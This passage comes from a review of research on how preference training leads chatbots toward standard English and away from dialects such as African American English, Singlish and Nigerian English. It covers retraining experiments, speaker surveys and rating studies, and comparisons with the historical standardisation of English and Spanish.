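Checkpoints show what changed during DPO but not which features of the data caused the change. The preference data contained very little direct evidence about dialect. The program detected AAE in only a few requests. For 87 per cent of those, the preferred and rejected replies contained equal amounts of AAE, and the average difference was close to zero.

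Kou and colleagues therefore retrained OLMo-2-1B with different preference data. They started from the published SFT checkpoint and ran DPO on 120,000 of the original pairs plus some new ones. In each new pair, the request was in AAE or Singlish, and the dialect version of a reply was preferred to the standard version. Control runs added the same number of pairs in which both replies were in standard English. The dialect pairs contained only some features of each dialect, and the researchers tested the model on the others to see whether it had learned to match the user's dialect in general.

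Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on the untrained features, although 20,000 pairs made up 14 per cent of the data. The researchers then added 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, in a test they had not originally planned. Convergence rose above the control in all four runs, by 0.090 in one and by 0.023 to 0.030 in the others. The model became more likely to write dialect but did not learn when to do so, and it used some in replies to people who had written in SAE. Its Singlish replies used the trained features at 1.07 to 9.47 times the user's own rate, while its AAE replies always used them at less than half the user's rate.

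They also tried the opposite, adding up to 5,000 pairs in which the standard version won, and convergence did not change. The model hardly used dialect in the first place, so it had almost no room to become more standard, and this result does not show that a preference for standard English has no effect.

Because of the overshooting, the researchers designed "calibrated accommodation pairs". In half of these, a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message is preferred to a standard reply. In a quarter, the same matched reply is preferred to an exaggerated one with dialect in every sentence. In the remaining quarter, the request is in SAE and the standard reply is preferred to the exaggerated one. Calibrated pairs again made up a third of the data. The table compares the results with those of the control and the original "one-sided" pairs.

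| OLMo-2-1B after retraining | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on untrained features | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect in Singlish replies (user's own level = 1) | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect in AAE replies (user's own level = 1) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words when the user asks for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

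Calibrated pairs raised convergence without putting dialect into replies to SAE users or noticeably harming the model's ability to follow instructions. Part of their advantage in the first row came from an improved program for making the pairs, and the calibration itself mainly kept the model from overusing dialect. One-sided pairs made with the same program raised convergence by 0.201 over the control, slightly more than the calibrated pairs did, but the model trained on them wrote Singlish replies containing more than ten times as much dialect as the user's request.

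The method met two of the five criteria the researchers set in advance, convergence and following instructions. It failed on calibration because its AAE replies were no closer to the user's level than before, and because the one-sided runs varied too much to establish the improvement in Singlish. It also failed to respond more strongly than the one-sided pairs when the user wrote more Singlish, but this was a poor criterion because a model that exaggerates everything will respond more strongly than one that matches its user. The third failure, which is more serious for a practical system, was that a user who explicitly asked for standard English still got some dialect.

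On the larger Qwen3-8B, calibrated pairs raised convergence by only 0.017, below the 0.02 minimum the researchers had set. One-sided pairs raised it by 0.154, so the model could evidently learn to answer in dialect from preferences. The problem was transferring the calibrated recipe to a different model. Whether AAE and Singlish speakers would want such replies is a separate question.

In one comparison run, the researchers used the dialect replies from the calibrated pairs as SFT examples, then ran DPO with pairs of standard replies. The finished model matched its users no more than the control did. They conclude that imitation is not enough and that the model has to learn from a contrast between replies. But DPO may have erased what SFT had taught. Measuring convergence between the two steps would distinguish these explanations. If the model answered AAE users in AAE after SFT and stopped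 after DPO, that would be the clearest evidence yet that preference training makes replies standard, even when its data contain no dialect to reject.

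## Asking what speakers of other varieties get, want and take up

Retraining a model to answer AAE and Singlish users in their own variety would improve it only if those users want such replies. Replies in standard English may already serve them well enough, because a chatbot's main job is to understand requests and answer them politely, whatever grammar it uses.

### How native speakers rated ChatGPT

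Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, AAE, and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. For each variety, they took about 50 real messages, such as personal letters, tweets and Reddit posts, and had GPT-3.5 reply.

They first looked for ten distinctive features of each variety. The replies kept 78 per cent of the SAE features and 72 per cent of the British ones, but only 16 per cent for Indian English, 13 for Nigerian, 10 for Kenyan and 2 to 4 for the other five. Nearly all the features GPT-3.5 kept are grammatical in both SAE and standard British English, so a model that wrote the same English to everyone would have scored well on both. The high figures therefore do not show that it adapted to Americans and Britons. Forty-five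 per cent of the British messages had British spelling, compared with about 5 per cent of the replies to them.

Native speakers of each variety then rated replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight were on average 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending, and scored 9 per cent lower for comprehension. (Smith and colleagues, an overlapping team, give the same study's figures as 22, 16, 12 and 10 per cent.) AAE was an exception, as its speakers found the replies no more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did, and replies to AAE were among the least demeaning.

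The comparison is less controlled than a matched guise test because different people rated the replies to each variety, and the replies answered different messages. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the messages' topics or how each group used the scale. Raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties about 10 per cent more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may see standard English itself as respectful. If so, the raters' own view of the standard affected the results.

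Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the user increased stereotyping in its replies by 9 per cent and reduced comprehension by 6 per cent. Native speakers rated GPT-4 only under this instruction. Its replies scored 10 per cent higher on comprehension than those of GPT-3.5 under the same instruction, but 18 per cent higher on stereotyping. One Singaporean rater found some "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Others enjoyed the replies, including a Nigerian who was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me".

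Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not describe current chatbots. Newer measurements, such as the accuracy gaps in *The Dialect Tax* and the standard English replies that Kou and colleagues got from commercial chatbots, do not show whether AAE speakers find today's replies condescending.

The problem also exists outside English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences from seven regional dialects with standard German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions about people. Labelling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model a sentence in dialect.

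### Hidden prejudice before and after preference training

A chatbot can reply politely to AAE and still associate it with bad qualities. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique to look for such associations, and Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, describe and reuse the method. The researcher puts a tweet into a frame such as "He says '…'. He is" and records how probable the model finds each of a list of traits as the next word. The researcher then repeats this with the tweet's SAE translation. The score for a trait is

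average of ln(probability after the AAE text ÷ probability after the SAE text)

If *lazy* were twice as probable after every AAE tweet as after its SAE translation, it would score ln 2, or 0.69. A negative score means the model associates the trait more with SAE. The traits come from studies of American students' ethnic stereotypes that began in 1933, and later participants rated how favourable each trait is.

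Hofmann and colleagues found that language models showed covert prejudice against AAE speakers, which affected the models' hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal convictions. Barnhart and colleagues add that the models trained with human feedback appeared to show the strongest covert biases. But off-the-shelf models differ in many other ways, including their size and the text they were trained on, so this is not strong evidence against preference training.

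Barnhart and colleagues therefore did the training themselves, applying DPO and two other preference methods to Llama 3 8B with Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Before training, the model associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. The pattern remained after all three methods. Mistral 7B began with a different pattern and kept it. Training for longer, using other preference datasets and translating the preference data into AAE made no meaningful difference.

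SFT made the associations harder to shift. When the researchers applied DPO directly to the base model, the average trait score in the matched texts moved by 0.175, a change of about 19 per cent in the probability ratio. When they ran SFT before DPO, it moved by 0.053, or about 5 per cent. These figures measure how far the score moved, not whether the model became fairer.

The same models also associated AAE with less prestigious jobs, but the strong correlation appeared when the AAE and SAE tweets differed in content, so the tweets' topics may explain part of it. The training was also light by commercial standards. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 had far more training, and its biases changed, but Barnhart and colleagues suspect that the extra training introduced new biases rather than removing the old ones.

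On this evidence, the prejudice is mostly in place by the end of pre-training, and preference training neither creates nor removes it. The same seems to be true of models' tendency to match some varieties more than others. A developer who trained a chatbot to answer in AAE would therefore still have to check it for prejudice against people who write that way.

### Which replies AAE speakers prefer

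Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want from AI in several situations, including a work assistant, a customer service bot, a teaching avatar and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, participants could choose standard English always, AAE always, automatic matching, a setting to switch between the two, or no preference.

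Most favoured either standard English or the setting. They preferred standard English in email and other formal situations, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic matching, which Kou and colleagues trained their model to do, was more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere. The results suggest that many people want to decide for themselves when a machine uses AAE, rather than have it automatically match how they write.

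AAE speakers who try chatbots in both varieties tend to prefer the one that uses SAE. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 498 AAE speakers. Each watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot suggested answers in SAE for one video and in AAE for the other, and the participant could accept each suggestion or choose "I'll figure it out myself". Participants relied more on the SAE chatbot, trusted it more, and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. The researchers had expected them to rely on, trust and like the AAE chatbot more.

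In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang also relied more on the standard chatbot, but they had no significant preference between the two, and the one that used their slang gave them a stronger sense of someone being there. The AAE speakers' preference therefore needs a more specific explanation than a general wish for chatbots to sound formal.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations, from settings such as healthcare and education, in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the results. The standard version scored best on every measure, most clearly on trustworthiness and suitability for the role, and ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE rose.

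The design favoured the standard version in one respect. The researchers rewrote only the chatbot's side of each conversation, and in the spoken test they gave the user a standard American voice. The students therefore encountered a chatbot using AAE with someone who had not used it first, rather than one replying in AAE to an AAE speaker.

In the spoken test, eight students preferred an African American voice to a standard voice reading the same standard wording. They also rated the African American voice with light AAE above the all-standard version for warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to engage, but heavy AAE did worse on most measures. With so few raters, these results are tentative. If they replicate, AAE speakers may welcome a chatbot that sounds like them but expect its grammar to be standard.

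### How good the dialect was

People may reject a chatbot's African American English (AAE) because it is bad AAE. In the study by Finch and colleagues, the versions with heavy AAE differed from the others mainly in having many more respellings, with an average of more than three pronunciation changes per turn. The chatbot was supposed to sound like a middle-aged woman, but the students said most versions sounded like a young man.

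Language models can do better than this. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models real examples of AAE and had them continue interviews and tweets. Then 228 Black Americans rated the models' continuations and the originals on a scale from −2 to +2, without knowing which were by people. They rated GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews 1.18 for containing AAE features, compared with 0.18 for what the speakers had really said, which shows that a model can use more dialect than real speakers do. They generally found the models' AAE believable and inoffensive, except for Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mocking AAE, against −0.79 for the originals.

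Adding more dialect features does not reliably make a reply sound more like the dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. One method, GRPO, rewarded replies largely for the number of dialect features a classifier detected, and produced the highest density of them. Two speakers of each variety then compared replies from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When they had to pick the most dialectal reply from three methods, none of the three pairs picked GRPO's most often.

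Those six speakers judged which replies sounded more dialectal, not which ones they would rather receive, so *DiaLLM* is not evidence about what speakers want. It is still relevant to studies that try to find out, because if researchers make dialect replies by maximising a feature count, speakers who reject them may be objecting only to how the replies were made.

### Choosing the standard or deferring to it

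AAE speakers who tell an AI assistant to write their emails in standard English may give the same answer in a survey for different reasons. One may think AAE is incorrect. Another may not think so, but know that a client will judge her by her grammar. A third may happily use AAE with friends but not want it from software.

The case for taking that answer at face value is that speakers of AAE know far more about it than developers do. Many already switch between AAE and standard English depending on who they are with, and may see a chatbot as another occasion for standard English. They also have reasons unrelated to correctness for objecting when a machine uses AAE. Smith and colleagues describe a "Gen Z Translator" add-on for ChatGPT that frequently produces AAE and presents it as Gen Z slang, without mentioning the Black communities it came from. An AAE speaker can dislike that because she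 values AAE, and it would be condescending to override her preference in the name of diversity.

The reason for doubt is that people whom a norm disadvantages often accept it, as the French Canadian students in Montreal did. Finch and colleagues suggest that their raters may have preferred standard English because technology has nearly always used it, and that more exposure to other varieties might change their minds. Sandoval and colleagues point to discrimination at work and in schools, which gives AAE speakers good reason to be cautious. A choice made to avoid discrimination is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the person would choose the same thing without that threat.

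Existing results fit both readings. Participants in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues wanted standard English most in formal settings. This looks like a considered choice, but it is also what the norm requires. The Danish pupils showed why it is valuable to measure what people do as well as what they say, and Basoah and colleagues measured both. However, they screened participants with questions about their use of AAE before the videos began, so many could have guessed that the study was about language.

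Better tests would look for situations in which the two readings predict different results:

| Test | If speakers are choosing freely | If they accept the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same AAE message as a friend's and as a chatbot's | They object to it only from the chatbot | They rate it low from both |
| Ask what sounds wrong in "he good" and in "what color he" | They object only to the second, which breaks AAE's own rules | They object to both |
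| Compare a private reply with a text that an employer will read | The preference weakens in private | The preference stays |
| Have them rate the advice in matched replies without mentioning language | They rate both versions alike | They trust the AAE version less |

AAE speakers should write the dialect versions, because otherwise poor imitation could produce the results in the right-hand column. None of the tests is decisive alone. For example, someone might trust an AAE reply less because she has learned to expect mistakes from chatbots that attempt the dialect. Letting people use a good AAE chatbot for several weeks would help rule this out, and would also test the suggestion about exposure. If their preference for standard replies faded, unfamiliarity was probably part of the reason for it.

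A woman who chooses standard English to please a client can help sustain the norm without believing in it. Her client sees another email in standard English and doesn't learn how she would rather write. Her motive matters less to the claim about entrenchment than whether the chatbot makes this kind of choice more common.

### Whether users write more like the chatbot

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how far ChatGPT and its users converge in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations. The study used up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, and compared the English ones with two sets of conversations between people. The measure was

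convergence = P(B uses a feature, given that A just used it) − P(B uses it at all)

where P means probability. If users put a negative word in 30 per cent of all their messages, but in 38 per cent of those that answer a message containing one, the score is 0.08.

| Who is adapting | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
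| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

Function words are grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. In every language, ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than they adapted to it. Blevins concludes that people adapt to a chatbot about as much as they would to another person. Negative words were an exception. ChatGPT's users scored 0.081 for convergence on these words, while conversations between people showed no detectable convergence.

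The formula makes these comparisons less secure than they look. It can be rewritten as

convergence = (1 − P(A uses the feature)) × (P(B uses it after A did) − P(B uses it after A did not))

If ChatGPT used an article in 98 per cent of its messages, its users' score for articles could not exceed 0.02, however closely they copied it. Long messages contain nearly every kind of function word, and the English ChatGPT conversations averaged roughly 430 tokens per exchange, compared with about 28 and 40 in the two human collections. Users' scores may therefore understate how much they adapt to ChatGPT. But some of ChatGPT's high score for nouns probably comes from answering the question, since a reply about a contract will contain the word *contract*.

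None of this is dialect, so it does not conflict with the finding that chatbots almost never match AAE. ChatGPT can repeat its user's nouns and negatives without ever writing *ain't*. Similarly, a user who picks up ChatGPT's pronouns has not necessarily switched from *keep* to *keeps*.

Users also did not become steadily more like ChatGPT as conversations went on. Blevins fitted 32 trends across languages, speakers and features, and the ten that were statistically significant went in both directions. Another 2026 study, by Chen and colleagues, found that English speakers grew closer to GPT-4o over a conversation, but only in their use of personal pronouns. *Mind the Style* (2026), which varied whether a chatbot was friendly or direct, found no clear sign that users adopted its style in short, task-focused exchanges.

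Writing assistants may have more influence than chatbots, because they put words directly into the user's text. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI system's suggestions moved users towards Western styles of writing. Accepting a suggestion changes the document, but not necessarily the user's habits. To show a lasting effect, a study would have to examine what people write after the assistant is switched off and whether they now think less of how they wrote before. A Western style is also broader than standard grammar, so an Indian writer who already used only standard forms can still adopt one.

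### How the norm might sustain itself

Smith and colleagues fear an end state they call "standard AI-generated language ideology", in which AI systems present some varieties, above all SAE, as the normal and appropriate way to write, and mark others as deviant or risky. In their account, a chatbot replies in standard English and serves speakers of other varieties less well, which gives those speakers a reason to "digitally code switch", or change to the standard when they use a machine. Because people tend to trust automated systems too much, these speakers may also come to believe that the machine's English is more correct.

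Researchers have measured the beginning of this chain much better than the end, where the change in users would have to reach the next model and close the loop:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Chatbots answer in standard English | Measured repeatedly, including in commercial chatbots in 2026 |
| Speakers of other varieties get worse service | Measured, though the ratings of condescension and stereotyping are for old models |
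| They switch to the standard to get better service | Reported for voice technology, but not established for written chatbots |
| They come to think the standard more correct | Argued from classrooms and from research on trust in machines |
| Their new habits or tastes shape the next model | Not measured |

The evidence on switching comes mainly from speech recognition, where speakers had a strong incentive to switch. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had error rates of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. They also cite research in which AAE speakers described changing how they talked in order to be understood. Written chatbots now give people much less reason to switch. The figures in *The Dialect Tax* suggest that someone who switched from AAE to SAE with GPT-5.5 would get about three more correct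 answers in a hundred. Few users would notice that difference. People might still switch out of habit, or because they expect to be misunderstood.

Smith and colleagues argue for the change in belief by analogy with American schools, where Black students who speak AAE feel compelled to adopt the standard, which affects how they see themselves. But a teacher corrects and marks a pupil's grammar, whereas a chatbot that answers "who keep dragging me" with advice in standard English corrects nothing, and the user may not notice that it replied in a different variety. An experiment could have AAE speakers use either a chatbot that writes standard English or one that matches their variety for some months, and compare their opinions of AAE before and after, with some of the questions disguised.

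The loop could also close even if AAE speakers kept writing exactly as before. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that the word filters developers use to clean web text remove non-standard English disproportionately often, so the next model would still be trained on too little AAE. The standard would then persist because of a decision about data, which developers could change without changing what users think of AAE.

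## Checking where the comparison with human standardisation fails

Several differences could undermine the comparison between chatbots and human standardisation. One is that developers can loosen a filter that removes too much non-standard English from training text, whereas nobody can adjust a society's beliefs about English in the same way.

The comparison holds in one respect. Among chatbots, as among people, one variety has become the standard although others were available, and its speakers have less to learn. The models that Kou and colleagues traced almost never answered in AAE even before preference training, so that stage did not select the variety. But no one planned the rise of London English either, so the comparison does not depend on anyone having chosen the standard.

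### Rules that nobody can look up

Standard English has dictionaries and grammar books. A developer's nearest equivalent is the document that sets out how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) treats these documents as one way designers pass on their own outlook, but adds that models commonly fail to follow them. Such a document can also call for clear and courteous replies without specifying whether *keep* is correct.

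People can still consult a chatbot about correctness. The linguist Christian Mair describes trying this in his lecture slides, *ChatGPT for linguists*. On 31 January 2024 he asked ChatGPT to correct all the errors in a paragraph that contained none by British standards. It changed "prevent this happening" to "prevent this from happening", "have we got to look" to "do we need to look" and "help us to maintain" to "help us maintain". It also respelled *standardising* with a *z*. When Mair asked whether it had really found no errors, it produced another version with "do we have to look".

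A dictionary gives every reader the same answer, and a reader who disagrees can look up the entry. ChatGPT gave two different answers to the same request and cited no rule for either. A student who trusted it would still have concluded that ordinary British grammar was wrong, so a chatbot can have some of the effect of a rulebook without a published set of rules. The exchange does not show that preference training caused the changes, and newer models may behave differently.

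### Raters who enforce someone else's English

Among people, norms of correctness have usually followed speakers of high status. Puttenham, for example, told poets to copy the English spoken at court. Many raters, by contrast, are low-paid workers whose own English the wider world does not treat as a standard. *From Bias to Positionality* mentions Kenyans who are paid a dollar an hour to choose between replies.

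They have more in common with teachers and copy editors. A copy editor who grew up saying "I done it" still corrects it in other people's manuscripts, and a village schoolteacher may mark down grammar that she uses with her own parents. Neither needs high status to enforce the norm, because the publisher or the education authority backs it.

Whether raters are like copy editors depends on what their judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own. OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT by their agreement with the researchers' labels, which suggests that it wanted them to extend the researchers' judgement. In that case the raters' status doesn't matter. It would matter if their judgements had authority of their own, because the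 model's English would then owe its position to people who have little prestige themselves.

Farhang Erfani (2026) offers a further reason why raters might not protect their own English. In Ugwuanyi's summary, Erfani argues that ideology "formats" people rather than imposing itself on them, so annotators absorb the system's assumptions about good language as they work, even when those assumptions devalue the way they speak. A rater who began by rejecting *keep* because the client would dislike it might come to hear it as a mistake, and schools can change teachers in the same way.

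This theory needs evidence from annotators. Ugwuanyi adds that they are typically told to put correctness, accuracy and consistency first, but the published InstructGPT instructions contain no rule about grammar or dialect. Researchers could test Erfani's claim by asking new raters what they think of forms from their own variety, and asking again after six months. Raters who became stricter only when judging replies for the client would have learned what the client wants, while those who also became stricter about messages from their friends would have absorbed the norm.

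Some evidence suggests influence in the other direction. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with Nigerian English. The base models were about equally close to Nigerian English, but later training moved Llama 2 closer and Llama 3.1 further away. The trained Llama 2 models also used significantly fewer contractions, which fits the way Nigerians use formal English to signal knowledge.

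If low-paid annotators shaped Llama 2's style, the influence ran from people with little status to a prestigious product, which is unusual in the history of language standards. But the two generations of Llama differ in many ways besides their annotators, and the comparison does not separate the effect of ratings from that of example replies. Schools also teach students to avoid contractions in formal writing, so the finding is not evidence that annotators could pass on a form they had learned to regard as an error.

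The low status of raters is therefore a poor objection to the comparison. A better one is that raters have less control over speakers than teachers do. A teacher who marks down "I done it" affects a pupil's grade, whereas a rater who rejects a reply containing *keep* affects only a model, and the user who wrote *keep* still gets advice.

That changes when people use the same models to edit or assess writing. Iker Erdocia, a linguist in Dublin, gives an example in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, a discussion published by Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues. He likes to write "avail of something", which is normal in Irish English, but human reviewers and AI writing assistants both flag it and suggest "avail themselves of". An author can ignore the software, but a reviewer who makes the same correction is harder to ignore. Whether a chatbot acts as a gatekeeper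 therefore depends on what people use it for, and chatting is one of the uses that give it less power.

### Whether the norm needs believers

People hold standard language ideology as a belief, and when one justification for it fails, they can look for another. A reward model only assigns a score to a reply, given a request. It holds no beliefs about people who say "I seen it", so a developer can retrain it to score *seen* above *saw* without having to refute any justification for the standard form.

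But even among people, much of the harm a norm does doesn't depend on belief. A clerk who rejects applicants for non-standard grammar because the office manual requires it excludes the same people as a clerk who does it out of contempt for them. Zajko's *Autocompleting inequality* analyses fine-tuning as a form of social ordering that begins with cultural dispositions encoded in the model. The word "disposition" is useful because a model can have a strong tendency to write standard English without believing anything about it.

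If everyone stopped believing tonight that standard English is more correct, chatbots would still write it tomorrow, because their parameters would be the same. Over the following years the norm would probably weaken, since raters and guideline writers would no longer have a reason to renew it and new training text would become more varied. Existing models can therefore keep writing standard English without anyone believing in the norm, but the norm probably needs people who believe in it to last through many generations of models.

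*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests how a model without beliefs might help to spread them. It treats a chatbot's choices of words and grammar as arguments about how language should work. Users cannot see who the annotators were or what they valued, so the rules seem to come from no one. "Argument" is too strong a word for a reply that just contains *keeps*, but people can learn a norm from unexplained examples, as children learn most of their grammar. Whether chatbots have this effect on adults remains untested.

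A chatbot's stated views about dialects are a poor guide to what its training rewarded. Mair found that ChatGPT could describe Nigerian English correctly but could not write it. A model could also explain that AAE has consistent rules and then change every "he good" in a user's draft to "he's good". An investigator should measure the model's edits and ignore its explanation.

### A model has no friends to sound like

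Stigmatised varieties survive partly because they express solidarity, as the covert prestige of local speech in Norwich suggests. West African Pidgin has spread widely without the highest official standing. *West African Pidgin* (2026), from the South African research institute STIAS, reports a lecture in which the linguist Kofi Yakpo contrasts Pidgin's path with that of colonial languages, which were "forcibly entrenched" in Africa. Many West Africans speak Pidgin and switch easily between it and languages such as English, Yoruba and Twi.

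Nothing comparable protects a variety inside a language model. An apprentice who learns to write "I did it" at work can still say "I done it" with his friends, but a model has no separate social life in which to keep a form, and training can remove it from the model's ordinary replies altogether. A model could therefore follow a norm more completely than people ever have. Training can turn a modest majority preference among raters into near-unanimity in the model's replies, which has no close parallel in the history of English.

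Users might supply the missing solidarity by rewarding a chatbot that sounds like them. Ugwuanyi cites interviews by Michel and colleagues (2025) in which users from the Global South felt alienated by the default voices of AI systems and described them as "not a representation of me". But the AAE speakers in the experiments by Basoah and colleagues preferred the chatbot that wrote standard English. A variety that marks membership of a group may sound false when something outside the group uses it, so the solidarity that keeps people speaking AAE could also lead them to prefer chatbots that don't use it.

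This difference makes a model's norm easier to push to an extreme. It also makes the norm less of a threat to African American English (AAE), because people who never hear AAE from a chatbot can go on using it with one another.

### A formal assistant

Perhaps raters have no view about varieties of English and just want an assistant that sounds professional. People expect a bank's letters to be formal without thinking less of customers who write casually. If raters apply the same expectation to chatbots, training will favour standard replies even though raters don't rank one variety above another.

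Raters have preferences about style that have nothing to do with dialect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models are all strongly biased towards features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. None of these belongs to any one variety of English, and a reply in AAE can have bullet points too. Emojis are informal, so raters seem to like text that looks attractive and carefully presented, whether or not it is formal.

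Kou and colleagues' results also support an explanation based on register. DPO made all ten models match casual standard English less. A theory about stigmatised dialects would not have predicted this, because casual standard English is still standard.

The best reply is that every variety has formal registers of its own. A rater who wanted only formality would accept a formal reply in AAE. One who rejects it because it "doesn't sound professional" has a concept of professionalism that already excludes AAE, and is therefore ranking varieties after all. Researchers could find out by having AAE speakers write formal and casual replies in both varieties and asking raters to compare them:

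| Replies compared | If raters care only about formality | If raters care only about variety |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AAE and formal standard | About even | Standard wins |
| Casual AAE and casual standard | About even | Standard wins |
| Formal AAE and casual standard | AAE wins | Standard wins |
| Formal standard and casual standard | Formal wins | About even |

Real raters would probably care about both, and the third comparison would show which matters more to them. Until someone runs such a test, register is the better explanation for the loss of casual English, which is the clearest change that preference training caused. Register does not explain the loss of British spelling, because *colour* is just as formal as *color*. It also can't explain why reward models penalised converted AAE when only the grammar changed, though clumsy conversion might.

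### Dialect on request and the option of retraining

OLMo-2-7B almost never used AAE features by default, but it used many when instructed to. This ability does not show that a prestige norm is absent, because a prestige norm governs what people treat as the default. A journalist who can write convincing dialect in a novel, for example, will still use standard English in a news report.

Some varieties are also hard to get even on request. Mair asked ChatGPT to put a passage about a politician into Nigerian English, which educated Nigerians use with one another and other English speakers can follow. ChatGPT returned Nigerian Pidgin, and did so again when he pointed this out. When he insisted on English, it produced an international English with no Nigerian features, and when he asked for something more Nigerian, it went back to Pidgin.

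His first prompt had asked for a text that sounded "really Naija" and supplied a list of words, some of which may have encouraged Pidgin. But two of his colleagues also got Pidgin with simpler prompts. In an example from Ugwuanyi and colleagues, Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result begins "People wey dey do research" and would not pass as academic writing in Nigeria or anywhere else. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher, got Pidgin when she asked another AI assistant for Nigerian English.

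Mair suggests that the problem may lie partly in the category. His hypothesis is that Nigerian English is an idea with a weak basis in actual usage, so a system that learns from usage cannot find it. The training text may instead have contained too little Nigerian English, or rarely labelled it as Nigerian. In the discussion with his colleagues, Mair does not choose between these explanations. Under any of them, a model that offers only American-sounding English or Pidgin does not give a Nigerian user the register in which she would write to her bank.

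The clearest difference from human standardisation is that a developer can change a model's default English by retraining it. Received Pronunciation (RP) took generations to win acceptance, and attitudes to it are still changing. Kou and colleagues partly succeeded in changing a small model's default English through retraining.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that developers may never make a technically possible change, because they have little commercial reason to if most customers are content. Retraining a model would also leave earlier models' standard English replies in people's documents and on the web, and it would not reset any opinions that users had formed. These are reasons to expect a norm to last, but one that depends on a single company's continuing choice is much less secure than one that millions of people teach their children. "Entrenched" is the wrong word for it unless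 something outside the company also sustains it.

### Who owns the norm

In Spanish, it is easy to see who is losing control because the language has an official authority, the Real Academia Española (RAE), founded in 1713. Schools and the media follow its dictionary and grammar. In *Language in the age of AI technology*, Erdocia, Schneider and Migge (2025) analysed the RAE's response to AI, mainly through a 2023 speech by its president, Santiago Muñoz Machado. He described the academy's rules as a "soft law" that people follow although the academy cannot punish them. He complained that some autocorrecting keyboards ignore almost a fifth of the words in its dictionary. On another occasion, he said that machines follow "the canon of Silicon Valley".

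Erdocia and colleagues interpret this as a struggle over who can speak in a "voice from nowhere", Susan Gal and Kathryn Woolard's phrase for language that has authority because it seems to belong to nobody in particular. RP once had this quality, and chatbot English has it too. The academy responds by presenting machine language as inauthentic and its own standard as the real language of Spanish speakers. As Erdocia and colleagues point out, the academy also promotes a neutral Spanish that belongs to no single country, and this is rather similar to the machine language it criticises.

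Their main concern is that private companies now decide what goes into language models and who may inspect it. Unlike states, companies do not make their rules through democratic politics. Britta Schneider's earlier article *Multilingualism and AI* argued that commercial language technology creates hierarchies between languages. The academy also used to deliberate in private, but it publishes its decisions, and people can criticise them. It changed some dictionary entries after public arguments on Twitter, possibly in response.

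Private ownership of the norm is not new for English, since Johnson and Walker also worked for a commercial market. Erdocia and colleagues suggest that AI may challenge languages with an official authority, such as Spanish and French, more than it challenges English.

The important difference is therefore that companies can keep preference training secret. Lippi-Green could open *Merriam-Webster's* and check it against its editors' claims. Nobody outside a company can count how often its raters rejected *keep*, or read the guidelines they followed, unless the company publishes the ratings and guidelines. Historians can still recover the origins of standard English that people have forgotten, but the origins of a chatbot's English may be unrecoverable from the start.

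Greater public control would not necessarily make the norm more tolerant. The academy has agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook to bring their products into line with its standards, and plans to certify the quality of the Spanish in digital systems. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that "sovereign AI", states' attempts to build their own models, moves the centre of the hierarchy without abolishing it. A national project such as India's BharatGen may reduce the dominance of English, but someone still has to decide which form of each language counts as standard.

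*Language in the age of AI technology* studies one institution's statements, and that institution has an interest in making the threat sound serious. It contains no evidence about preference training or the habits of Spanish speakers. However, its argument about accountability does not depend on such evidence, because secrecy prevents outsiders from checking any of the other claims about raters.

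### More uniform and more varied at once

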